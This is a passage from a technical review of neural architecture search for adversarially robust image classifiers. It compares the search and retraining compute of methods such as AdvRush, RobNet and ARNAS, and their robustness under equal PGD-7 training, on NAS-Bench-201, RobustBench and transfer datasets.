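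The table applies this count to complete searches and assumes 200 epochs of PGD-7 wherever the chosen network still needs adversarial retraining.

| Method | Search or shared training | Cost in standard epochs | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-level training | None | 0 | 1,600 |
| AdvRush | 60 epochs | About 80 | 1,600 |
| SDARTS-ADV | 50 epochs | 225 | 1,600 |
| Anti-Bandit NAS | 132 epochs with FGSM | 264 | 1,600 |
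| PGD Search | 50 epochs with PGD-7 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Robust scratch ticket | 160 epochs with PGD-7 | 1,280 | None |
| ProARD | 660 epochs, assuming ten-step attacks | About 7,900 | None |

Measured times agree only roughly with the pass count. Second-order DARTS makes five passes where the first-order variant makes two, and Chen and Hsieh list the two searches at 1.0 and 0.4 GPU days, which matches the predicted ratio. But SDARTS-ADV took 3.25 times as long as first-order DARTS on CIFAR-10 and only twice as long on NAS-Bench-1Shot1, although the pass count implies a ratio of 4.5. An attack doesn't need gradients for the weights, and skipping them can shorten a pass by about a third, which may explain part of the difference. For weight-level training the count seems too low, since Feng and colleagues found that adversarial training took more than ten times as long as standard training.

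Passes also differ in how much compute they take. Hosseini and colleagues searched with eight cells and 16 initial channels, then retrained with 20 cells and 36 channels, which are common settings for DARTS-based methods. The retrained network has 2.5 times as many cells, and the extra channels make each convolution take about five times as much compute. But a DARTS supernet cell runs 56 convolutions (four on each of 14 edges), while a finished cell has at most eight. Overall, a pass through the finished network takes up to 1.8 times as much compute as one through the supernet, so the table tends to overstate the search's share of the total for these methods.

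### RobNet's candidates

RobNet is missing from the table because Guo and colleagues do not state how long they trained their supernet. They fine-tuned 1,000 candidate architectures for three adversarial epochs each, for a total of 3,000 epochs, or 15 full training runs of 200 epochs. Their study of where to place convolutions sampled another 300 architectures, which at three epochs each would add 900 epochs, or 4.5 runs. Most of this was research into what makes an architecture robust, and anyone who accepts the findings can skip it.

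Choosing the RobNets took far less compute. Each of the three cell-based networks was the best of 50 candidates, and fine-tuning those 50 took 150 epochs in total, or three quarters of a training run. For RobNet-free, the FSP filter reduced 300 candidates to 68, so fine-tuning took 204 epochs, about one run, instead of 900. Computing the FSP distances offsets a little of that saving but requires no training.

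These figures don't account for differences in network size, although a sparse candidate needs less computation per pass than a dense one. They also exclude the supernet's training. If that took 200 epochs, it would add another run, and finding and training RobNet-free would take about three times as many passes as training one fixed network.

*HERCULES* lists the compute for RobNet's search as fine-tuning a pre-trained supernet. This understates the compute, because Guo and colleagues adversarially trained the supernet as part of their method. Feng and colleagues timed a similar search in the DARTS space. Training the supernet adversarially took 6.3 GPU days, and evaluating sampled architectures with its weights took another 2.2.

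### Reported search times

The next table lists published figures for the compute used by searches. A GPU day is one graphics processor running for a day, so the amount of computation it represents depends on the processor.

| Search | Reported cost | GPU | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS, 100 epochs | 8 hours | GTX 1080 Ti | Chen and Hsieh |
| SDARTS-ADV, 100 epochs | 16 hours | GTX 1080 Ti | Chen and Hsieh |
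| SDARTS-ADV, CIFAR-10 search | 1.3 GPU days | GTX 1080 Ti | Chen and Hsieh |
| DSRNA-CB | 4.0 GPU days | GTX 1080 Ti | Hosseini and colleagues |
| DSRNA-Jacobian | 0.4 or 1.0 GPU days | GTX 1080 Ti | Hosseini and colleagues |
| RACL | 0.5 GPU days | RTX 2080 Ti | Feng and colleagues |
| AdvRush | 0.7 GPU days | RTX 2080 Ti | Feng and colleagues |
| RobNet | Over 3.3 GPU days (estimate) | RTX 2080 Ti | Feng and colleagues |
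| Zero-cost proxy | 0.017 GPU days | RTX 2080 Ti | Feng and colleagues |
| ARNAS | 50 epochs | RTX 2080 Ti | Ou and colleagues |

DSRNA-Jacobian has two figures because its paper reports 1.0 GPU days in the comparison table and 0.4 in the text. Feng and colleagues use the 0.4 figure. They report their search costs in GPU days on an RTX 2080 Ti, but their DSRNA figure matches one that Hosseini and colleagues measured on a GTX 1080 Ti. They may have copied some figures from earlier papers, so the hardware listed for RACL and AdvRush is uncertain too.

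Comparisons between papers can easily mislead. Second-order DARTS takes 1.0 GPU days in Chen and Hsieh's table and 4.0 in Hosseini and colleagues' table. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that DSRNA gains robustness without a significant increase in search time. That conclusion is fair if DARTS takes 4.0 GPU days, but if it takes 1.0, DSRNA-CB needs four times as much GPU time.

Comparisons within one paper are safer. *Robust Neural Architecture Search* (2023) describes two versions of a method called RNAS, which is unrelated to the RNAS of Qian and colleagues. The search took 4.3 GPU days with RNAS-max and 0.5 with RNAS-uniform, which found an architecture with a slightly lower error on clean images (2.60% against 2.65%). RNAS-max therefore used 8.6 times as much GPU time without improving clean accuracy.

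Ou and colleagues write that the ARNAS search needs no extra computation because it saves and reuses gradients. This is true of the step that combines the two gradients, but the search still runs PGD-7 on both halves of the data. By the pass count, it needs at least the 400 standard epochs that PGD Search needs, and probably more because it also uses second-order updates.

### Search and retraining together

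These times exclude the adversarial retraining that nearly every method still needs. If that retraining takes four GPU days, the total with AdvRush's search is 4.7 GPU days, and the search accounts for 15% of it. The zero-cost proxy makes the search about 40 times faster, but the total only falls to just over four GPU days. With the adversarially trained supernet, the total is 12.5 GPU days, and the search takes about twice as many GPU days as the retraining.

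Once a search takes minutes, making it faster hardly matters. *TRNAS* (2025), another method that scores untrained networks, searches in about 0.02 GPU days on an RTX 4090. It then retrains the chosen network with PGD-7 for 120 epochs, which takes as much compute as 960 standard epochs. *TRNAS* also reports that the proxy from Feng and colleagues takes 4.7 seconds per architecture, about three times what the original figure implies, despite the newer GPU. Even at that speed, scoring 1,000 architectures takes less than an hour and a half.

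The chosen architecture can affect total compute more than the search does. The ARNAS network needs 2.3 times as many operations per image as the DARTS network, so retraining it takes about as much compute as 3,700 standard epochs of the DARTS network, compared with 1,600 for retraining the DARTS network itself. The extra 2,100 epochs are roughly five times the minimum compute for the search. The larger network also takes more compute every time someone uses it.

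Published search times usually cover one search with settings that already work, and finding those settings can take a lot of compute. Mok and colleagues retrained five architectures from AdvRush and six from adversarial searches, at 200 epochs of PGD-7 each. That equals 17,600 standard epochs, far more than AdvRush's own search. The search itself may also be repeated. In the four simplified search spaces, Chen and Hsieh ran each method four times and kept the best architecture, which quadruples the search time.

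### When a search pays

For a single network, a search always adds computation, because the chosen architecture needs adversarial training just as a standard one would. AdvRush adds about 5% to the number of passes, so even a small gain in robustness could justify it. A RobNet-style search may triple the total, and the same computation could instead train a much larger standard network. Reusing a published cell requires no search. Mok and colleagues, for example, released their code and model files for AdvRush.

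A search has a better chance of saving computation when someone needs networks for many devices. Let S be the cost of the shared training, R the cost of training one network separately and r the cost of adding a device after the shared training. Sharing is cheaper for N devices when

S + N · r < N · R, or N > S / (R − r)

ProARD's students need no retraining, so r is close to zero. Its shared training takes 660 epochs, including 300 for the teacher. If training a separate network also takes 300 epochs, with the same compute per epoch, S is 2.2 times R, and ProARD uses less compute than separate training when there are three or more devices.

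This estimate leaves out the computation Mousavi and colleagues used to measure 2,000 students for training their accuracy predictor. If they ran PGD-20 on 10,000 images for each student, the attacks alone needed 400 million image passes, or 8,000 standard epochs, about as much as all of the training. Including the attacks doubles S to roughly 4.4 times R and moves the break-even point to the fifth device. The true figure is probably lower because many students are smaller than the teacher.

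For 50 devices, ProARD would then reduce computation by a factor of between 11 and 23 compared with separate training, well short of the factor of 60 that Mousavi and colleagues report.

The formula gives a different result for methods that retrain a network for every device. Retraining takes about as much compute as training a standard network of the same size, so R − r is close to zero or negative, and no number of devices makes up for the compute used by the search. The search is then worthwhile only if it finds better networks.

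When a cell is transferred to a larger dataset, the search takes little compute compared with training the final network. Feng and colleagues estimate that ordinary adversarial training on ImageNet would take thousands of GPU days, so even an 8.5-GPU-day search on CIFAR-10 with an adversarially trained supernet would add less than 1%. The greater risk is that the cell transfers poorly, which would waste the whole ImageNet run. Their own architecture beat P-DARTS on CIFAR-10 but was seven points less robust under PGD-20 on Tiny-ImageNet.

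### Cheaper adversarial training

One-step adversarial training uses FGSM, usually from a random starting point, and needs two passes per batch instead of eight. "Free" adversarial training uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation. It repeats every batch several times so that the perturbation can build up, and reduces the number of epochs by the same factor. With four repeats, as Guo and colleagues used on ImageNet, 50 epochs give as many weight updates as 200 ordinary epochs.

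| Training method | Passes per weight update | Cost in standard epochs | AdvRush's search, relative to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7, 200 epochs | 8 | 1,600 | 5% |
| One-step, 200 epochs | 2 | 400 | 20% |
| "Free", 50 epochs with four repeats | 1 | 200 | 40% |

Thus, when training needs less compute, a search on clean images needs more relative to training. Searches that train adversarially can also use less compute. With one-step attacks, PGD Search would need 100 standard epochs instead of 400, which is still a quarter of the compute needed for retraining. The same change did little harm to SDARTS-ADV and would reduce its search from 225 standard epochs to 75.

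One-step training also makes it more practical to do without a supernet. Four one-step runs take as much compute as one PGD-7 run, so with the compute for one PGD-7 run, a researcher could train four candidate architectures separately and compare them directly under a stronger attack.

Catastrophic overfitting reduces the saving in compute. If half of all one-step runs collapse, as in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, and the collapse is only noticed at the end, a successful run takes two attempts on average. Together they use as much compute as 800 standard epochs, which is half of what PGD-7 uses instead of a quarter. The safeguard in that 2026 paper would restore most of the saving if it proves reliable in other settings.

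Recent architecture research uses both one-step and multi-step adversarial training. In 2025, Feng and colleagues used one-step training for 30 epochs on ImageNet, where PGD-7 required too much compute, but kept PGD-7 for CIFAR-10. TRNAS (2025) and NERO-Net (2026) also used PGD-7 for their final networks. On small datasets, multi-step retraining is therefore still the main use of compute for methods with a fast search.

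## How much robustness the architecture adds to adversarially trained weights

Nearly every method retrains its chosen network adversarially, and this retraining could account for most of the final robustness. To measure what the architecture adds, researchers must train different architectures the same way and compare their robustness. They have done this for every architecture in one small search space and for a few networks selected from larger spaces.

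### Every architecture in one search space

Wu and colleagues built their benchmark on NAS-Bench-201, a search space small enough to train every distinct architecture. Each of a cell's six edges can be a 3×3 convolution, a 1×1 convolution, average pooling, the identity or zero. These five options give 5⁶ = 15,625 possible cells, but only 6,466 are distinct, because identities and zeros can make two different wirings equivalent. They trained all 6,466 with PGD-7 for 50 epochs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced ImageNet with 120 classes and 16×16-pixel images. With three random seeds per dataset, this took about 58,000 training runs and 107,000 GPU hours.

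They measured accuracy on clean images, under FGSM and PGD-20 at 3/255 and 8/255, and under AutoAttack at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, they report that accuracy under FGSM ranges from roughly 40% to 70%. They don't state the attack size, but it must be 3/255, because the most robust architecture reaches 69.8% at 3/255 and only 53.7% at 8/255.

It is easy to find an architecture close to the best one, even though the spread between architectures is 30 points. Random search came within about a point of the best architecture's 48.2% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. Three methods that score untrained networks (KNAS, EigenNAS and NASWOT) did equally well, with 47.1% or 47.2%. A fourth, NASI, reached only 37.9%.

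The architectures that DARTS and AdvRush chose in this space were much less robust, and after adversarial training they also classified only 33.2% and 58.7% of clean images correctly, compared with 79.4% for the most robust architecture. Across the whole space, the rankings by clean and PGD accuracy have a Spearman correlation of 0.985, so an architecture that classifies clean images well after adversarial training is usually robust too.

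These networks are small and were trained for only 50 epochs, so the differences between larger networks might be bigger or smaller. The rankings were similar on all three datasets, which Wu and colleagues take as support for searching on a small dataset and transferring the result to a larger one. *HERCULES* describes the benchmark as a common framework for evaluating future methods.

### The same architectures without adversarial training

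*Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023) had already evaluated the same 6,466 architectures after normal training. It used FGSM, 40-step PGD, Square Attack and APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size. The attack sizes ranged from 0.1/255 to 8/255.

Both teams also ran local search, which starts from one architecture and keeps moving to a better neighbour. The table shows the average results of 100 searches on CIFAR-10 that used only clean accuracy to compare architectures.

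| Training | Attack | Best architecture | Chosen by clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | FGSM, 1/255 | 69.2% | 64.0% |
| Normal | PGD-40, 1/255 | 58.9% | 41.2% |
| Normal | APGD, 1/255 | 54.0% | 18.7% |
| Adversarial | FGSM, 8/255 | 53.7% | 53.3% |
| Adversarial | PGD-20, 8/255 | 48.2% | 47.8% |

With normal training, choosing an architecture without considering robustness lowers accuracy under APGD by 35 points, even though the attack is only an eighth of the usual size. With adversarial training, it lowers accuracy by less than half a point. The comparison is slightly uneven because the three best figures for normal training probably come from different architectures.

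Architecture alone also gives much less robustness than adversarial training does. Wu and colleagues averaged accuracy over FGSM and PGD attacks at 3/255 and 8/255. The best architecture in their dataset of adversarially trained networks averaged about 60%, while the best in Jung and colleagues' dataset of normally trained networks averaged about 30%.

Jung and colleagues also compared 408 cells with exactly two 3×3 convolutions and no 1×1 convolutions, all with the same number of weights. Accuracy averaged over all attacks and perturbation sizes ranged from 21% to 40%, and they concluded that careful wiring could double a network's robustness. But that average includes perturbations as small as 0.1/255, so it is weak evidence about robustness to attacks at 8/255. In most of the 20 best cells, the convolutions came one after the other, and none had a convolution directly connecting the cell's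 input to its output. Guo and colleagues had found something similar in RobNet's search space, where convolutions helped more on direct edges than on skip edges.

Jung and colleagues also used the dataset to test the measures behind DSRNA and AdvRush, which are the size of a network's Jacobian and the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian with respect to the image. Both measures ranked the architectures well for FGSM and for very small perturbations under the other attacks, but poorly for larger perturbations, especially under APGD.

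### Seven networks with the same training

The DARTS space contains far too many networks to train them all, so researchers compare a few chosen ones. Mok and colleagues trained AdvRush and six other architectures on CIFAR-10 with identical PGD-7 settings. They repeated the training with a weight decay of 0.0005 instead of 0.0001. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every step to discourage overfitting. The last two columns show accuracy under PGD-20 for each weight decay, and all attacks are at 8/255.

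| Architecture | Parameters (millions) | Clean | AutoAttack | PGD-20, decay 0.0001 | PGD-20, decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 | 84.1% | 43.2% | 45.9% | 47.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 7.0 | 86.0% | 47.5% | 50.5% | 51.2% |
| DARTS | 3.3 | 85.2% | 46.8% | 50.5% | 53.1% |
| P-DARTS | 3.4 | 85.4% | 48.5% | 51.3% | 50.1% |
| RobNet-free | 5.6 | 85.0% | 48.6% | 52.1% | 50.4% |
| RACL | 3.6 | 84.6% | 47.6% | 50.6% | 52.8% |
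| AdvRush | 4.2 | 87.3% | 50.0% | 53.1% | 54.6% |

Under AutoAttack, AdvRush beats DARTS by 3.3 points and P-DARTS by 1.5. These two are better baselines for a robust search than ResNet-18, because they come from similar search spaces and their searches considered only clean accuracy. AdvRush beats ResNet-18, the weakest network in the table, by almost seven points with fewer than half as many parameters.

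The other two robust methods have no clear advantage over P-DARTS. RACL is about a point behind it, and RobNet-free is level with it. RobNet-free's figure is uncertain, though. Mok and colleagues report in their introduction that AdvRush leads RobNet-free by 3.04 points, which would put RobNet-free at about 47.0%, below both P-DARTS and RACL.

Changing the weight decay changes most of the ranking. Plain DARTS gains 2.7 points and moves from sixth place to second, ahead of RACL and RobNet-free. The five networks between AdvRush and ResNet-18 nearly reverse their order (Spearman correlation −0.8). P-DARTS and RobNet-free each lose more than a point, although Mok and colleagues write that every architecture improved. AdvRush is first and ResNet-18 last with both settings, so the comparison is reliable only at the extremes.

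Mok and colleagues compared PGD Search with a 60-epoch DARTS search, which is the same as AdvRush's search without the penalty and so isolates the penalty's effect. The penalty added about one point of accuracy under PGD-20 and three points of clean accuracy. The DARTS architecture in the table was about 1.6 points less robust than the one from the 60-epoch search, so the gap between the two DARTS architectures was larger than AdvRush's lead over the better one.

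Ou and colleagues later published a similar table for ARNAS. They probably copied five of its rows from Mok and colleagues, because the figures match to the last digit. The AdvRush and RACL figures differ. Under AutoAttack, AdvRush is lower in the later table, at 49.3%, and RACL is higher, at 48.6%, which reduces the gap between them from 2.4 points to 0.7.

ARNAS has the highest AutoAttack accuracy in that table, 52.7%, but it needs almost twice as many operations per image as AdvRush. NADAR is second, with 50.4% and 4.4 million parameters. It starts from a network with good clean accuracy and searches for an additional structure that makes the network more robust with little loss of clean accuracy.

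### Random baselines, repeated searches and equal sizes

Neither paper includes random architectures from its own search space. Without them, readers can't tell how much robustness comes from the search and how much from the space, which already excludes many bad designs. Mok and colleagues suggest that the dense connections of the DARTS space make its architectures robust. If so, a random cell from that space might also be robust.

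The random baseline also needs as many attempts as the search. Suppose the robust accuracy of random cells follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten cells will then be about 1.5 points above the average. A researcher who runs a search with several settings and reports the best result benefits in the same way, even if the search is no better than chance.

Each architecture also needs to be trained several times. Ning and colleagues found half a point of variation between runs. If that is the standard deviation, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so a one-point lead could easily be due to chance. Averaging five runs of each architecture would reduce the standard deviation of the difference to about 0.3 points.

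Even this would not capture the variation between searches. Ou and colleagues ran the ARNAS search with four random seeds but compared only the operations it chose, not the robust accuracy of the resulting networks. The published figures for DARTS suggest the variation can be large. Qian and colleagues measured 40.0% accuracy under AutoAttack for DARTS after PGD-7 training, almost seven points below the figure from Mok and colleagues. Yet the two teams' figures for ResNet-18 and RobNet-free agree to within half a point. The teams may have used different DARTS cells, or the cell may be unusually sensitive to the training settings.

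Differences in size are easier to correct. AdvRush has 27% more parameters than DARTS and needs 22% more operations. Both grow roughly with the square of the number of channels, so a DARTS network that starts with 40 channels instead of the usual 36 would have about 23% more of each, nearly matching AdvRush. Training that network alongside AdvRush would show how much of AdvRush's lead comes from the cell.

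The published operation counts are not always accurate enough for such a correction. Ou and colleagues list 38 million operations for ResNet-18 and 800 million for RobNet-free, which puts ResNet-18 at about 5% of RobNet-free's count. Ning and colleagues put it at about 70%. The 38 million figure is probably for the ImageNet version of ResNet-18, which shrinks the image in its first layers.

Which measure of size researchers equalise also matters. Mok and colleagues observed that robust architectures tend to have more parameters. Ou and colleagues, however, cite evidence that additional parameters can reduce robustness, and suggest that earlier studies reached opposite conclusions because they ignored the number of operations.

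### Better training and hand-designed networks

A better training recipe can close most of the gap between ResNet-18 and a searched network. Under PGD-100 on CIFAR-10, Mok and colleagues measured 45.5% accuracy for ResNet-18 and 52.8% for AdvRush. Ning and colleagues' better-trained ResNet-18 reached 51.5% under the same attack.

The effect is similar on CIFAR-100. Mok and colleagues measured 21.4% for ResNet-18 and 30.2% for AdvRush under PGD-20, while Ning and colleagues measured 29.7% for ResNet-18. AdvRush might also improve with the better recipe, so these figures don't show that the two architectures are equally good.

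Researchers have also improved architectures by hand. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) varied the depth and width of different parts of a WideResNet. According to Ou and colleagues, Huang's team found that the same change could affect accuracy and robustness differently depending on where in the network it was made. This finding led Ou and colleagues to use different cells in different parts of ARNAS.

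The most robust network that Huang and colleagues found is WideResNet-34-R. With 500,000 additional training images, it reached 61.6% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, or 62.5% in a second version, according to *RobustBench*, the model list that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain. An ordinary WideResNet-34-10 from another team, also trained with additional data, did slightly better, at 62.8%. Because the two teams trained their networks differently, we can't tell from the list how much the redesign helped, but other improvements evidently had an effect of similar size.

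Later designs use more elaborate rules, as in *RobArch*, whose small model beat a much larger WideResNet. *Robust Principles* led to the best redesigned network, RaWideResNet-70-16, which has 71.1% robust accuracy in the RobustBench list. That is only 0.4 points more than the 70.7% of the entry directly below it, an ordinary WideResNet-70-16 of the same nominal depth and width, though here too the training may differ.

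### Larger networks and more data

The RobustBench list also contains several models that differ mainly in size or training data. In a WideResNet's name, the first number is its depth in layers and the second is how many times wider it is than the basic design. PreActResNet-18 is closely related to ResNet-18. The table compares robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and includes the AdvRush result from Mok and colleagues for comparison.

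| What changed | Before | After | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture: P-DARTS to AdvRush | 48.5% | 50.0% | 1.5 |
| Size: PreActResNet-18 to WideResNet-70-16, with 100 million generated images | 58.5% | 66.1% | 7.6 |
| Size: WideResNet-28-10 to WideResNet-70-16, with newer generated images | 67.3% | 70.7% | 3.4 |
| Data: additional images for WideResNet-70-16 | 57.1% | 65.9% | 8.7 |
| Data: newer generated images for WideResNet-70-16 | 66.1% | 70.7% | 4.6 |

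Every row except the last compares two models from the same paper. The last compares a 2021 model with a 2023 one, so part of its gain may come from other changes in training. Size and architecture also overlap, since a WideResNet-70-16 and a PreActResNet-18 differ in both. But making a network deeper and wider doesn't require architecture search.

Additional data can improve robustness more than an architecture search, even in a small network. PreActResNet-18 trained with 100 million generated images reaches 58.5%, almost six points above ARNAS, the most robust searched network in Ou and colleagues' table. This is also far above the 43.2% that Mok and colleagues measured for ResNet-18 without additional data, though the two models' training differed in other ways too.

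These gains require a lot of computation and, for real images, more data. A searched cell could still be useful in a phone or another device that can't run a large network. Generated images can also improve a small network without making it slower to use, so combining them with a good cell may be the best approach. Mok et al. and Ou et al. trained their searched networks only on the standard datasets. Training AdvRush, P-DARTS and PreActResNet-18 on the same generated images would show whether the searched cell keeps its lead.

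*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that studies of WideResNets on CIFAR-10 found that robust accuracy rises with model size and training data but levels off near 90%. One reason is that some attacked images no longer clearly belong to their original class and fool people as well. The best current models are well below 90%.

### The current RobustBench leaders

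No leading CIFAR-10 entries date from 2025 or 2026. The 98 models that Bunzel had collected from RobustBench as of July 2026 were published between 2018 and 2024. RobustBench's top-ranked model is a WideResNet-94-16 from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). It was trained with 300 million generated images and has 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% robust accuracy. A smaller network from the same paper, WideResNet-82-8, ranks third with 71.6% robust accuracy.

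None of the 58 highest-ranked models uses a searched architecture, judging by the architectures that Croce and colleagues list. The only architecture-level method among them is HYDRA, the pruning method from Sehwag and colleagues. Its WideResNet-28-10 ranks 46th, with 89.0% clean accuracy and 57.1% robust accuracy. The 58th model has 54.9% robust accuracy, and the published AutoAttack results for ARNAS and AdvRush would place both below it.

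The searched networks rank low partly because they are smaller and were trained on less data. They have around five million parameters and were trained without generated images, while most of the leaders are large WideResNets trained with additional data. The current record was reached without a searched architecture, but the ranking can't show how well one would do with the same resources.

The structural change in the second-placed model adds less robustness than the standard AutoAttack result suggests. The model is the leading WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse, an operation that simplifies the feature maps, added after training. Under the standard AutoAttack, MeanSparse raised robust accuracy from 73.7% to 75.3%. An adapted attack, which replaces the operation's unhelpful gradient with an approximation that PGD can follow, lowered it to 73.1%, slightly below the result for the unmodified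 network. The 75.28% in Bunzel's survey is the standard AutoAttack figure.

Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, faced a similar problem with a new output layer. The layer compares the final features with a typical example of each class and chooses the nearest, whereas an ordinary output layer multiplies the features by a set of weights. It can be added to an adversarially trained network with little further training. But the choice of examples depends on the ordinary layer's prediction, which can change abruptly and gives an attacker poor gradients, so Wang also attacked substitute models, including the original classifier, and tested the resulting images on the modified network.

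Croce and colleagues exclude defences from the ranking if their predictions involve randomness, their gradients are generally zero, or they run an optimisation loop for each prediction. They do so because such defences often only make gradient attacks harder to run. This rules out R2S, Fu and colleagues' method of switching between scratch tickets at random, although a single ticket with a fixed mask would be eligible.

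### ImageNet and other datasets

Most comparisons with equal training use much smaller images than full-size ImageNet. Wu and colleagues used images of only 16 by 16 pixels. The largest dataset used by Mok and colleagues and by Ou and colleagues was Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels. The main ImageNet evidence for a searched architecture still comes from Guo and colleagues, whose RobNet-large was about one point more robust than the much larger ResNet-152.

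On Tiny-ImageNet, the advantage over hand-designed networks disappears when the comparison includes a large hand-designed network. The table combines PGD-20 results from Mok and colleagues and Ou and colleagues.

| Architecture | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 21.4% | 13.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 28.7% | 18.1% |
| P-DARTS | 25.8% | 22.7% |
| AdvRush | 30.2% | 23.6% |
| ARNAS | 29.5% | 21.5% |
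| WideResNet-34-12 | not reported | 24.8% |

AdvRush leads P-DARTS by 4.3 points on CIFAR-100 but by less than one on Tiny-ImageNet. ARNAS, clearly ahead on CIFAR-10, falls behind both on Tiny-ImageNet. AdvRush and ARNAS both searched for their architectures on CIFAR-10, so these results suggest that an advantage of a few points there may not transfer to a harder dataset.

The SVHN results for AdvRush and ARNAS look much better, but they need checking. AdvRush reached 91.1% under PGD-20 and ARNAS 92.0%, compared with 69.5% for ResNet-18. Guo and colleagues had measured only 55.6% for RobNet-free under PGD-100, and Ning and colleagues 56.9%. Mok and colleagues suggest that a robust architecture may be enough on easy datasets, even without advanced training methods. Misleading gradients are another possible explanation, and neither Mok and colleagues nor Ou and colleagues report AutoAttack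 results for SVHN.

### Transformers

All the searched networks in these comparisons are convolutional. Wu and colleagues list the lack of vision transformers as a limitation of their benchmark. Findings about where to place convolutions may not apply to transformers, because their attention mechanism lets distant parts of an image influence one another directly.

The RobustBench list includes three versions of XCiT, a hand-designed transformer, with 56.1% to 57.6% robust accuracy and 90.1% to 91.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. PreActResNet-18 trained with generated images is slightly more robust, at 58.5%, but its clean accuracy is lower, at 87.4%. The teams trained their models differently, so these figures don't establish which kind of architecture is better.

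### Unfamiliar attacks

An attacker who can't see a network's weights may compute a perturbation on another network and hope that it transfers. Mok and colleagues tested every pair of their seven adversarially trained networks this way with PGD-20. AdvRush had the highest accuracy against perturbations from each of the other six, between 65.4% and 68.5%. Its lead over the runner-up, which was always P-DARTS or RobNet-free, was at most 1.1 points. On clean images it led those two networks by about two points. The transferred attacks reduced its accuracy slightly more than they reduced the runners-up's, so its advantage seems to come from its higher clean accuracy.

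A good architecture also gives little protection against perturbations much larger than those used in training. Wu and colleagues tested NAS-Bench-201 cells trained with perturbations of size 8/255. They took the most robust cell at each number of zeroed edges and increased the size of the PGD attack.

| Zeroed edges (of six) | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.3% | 17.7% | 0.8% |
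| 2 | 47.1% | 17.4% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 31.9% | 13.9% | 1.9% |

At 8/255 the densest cell leads the sparsest by 16 points. The lead falls to four points at 16/255, and at 32/255 the attack almost always succeeds against all three cells.

CIFAR-10-C tests robustness to image changes that don't come from an attacker. It contains CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. Wu and colleagues ranked adversarially trained cells by PGD accuracy at 8/255 and by accuracy on each corruption at the highest severity. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was more than 0.9 for 14 of the 15 corruptions and −0.57 for the other, reduced contrast. Much of the agreement probably comes from cells that classify everything poorly. But Jung and colleagues found that after normal training, the rankings for different corruptions were mostly unrelated.

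Adversarial training can lower accuracy on some corruptions, whatever the architecture. In an example from Croce and colleagues with 1,000 images and the heaviest fog, a normally trained network classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained ones classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training still helps on average across all the corruptions. Adversarially trained networks may also fail on simple shifts and rotations. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* notes that even state-of-the-art models are vulnerable to these. A search that measures only small, norm-bounded perturbations does not select for architectures that handle these changes well.
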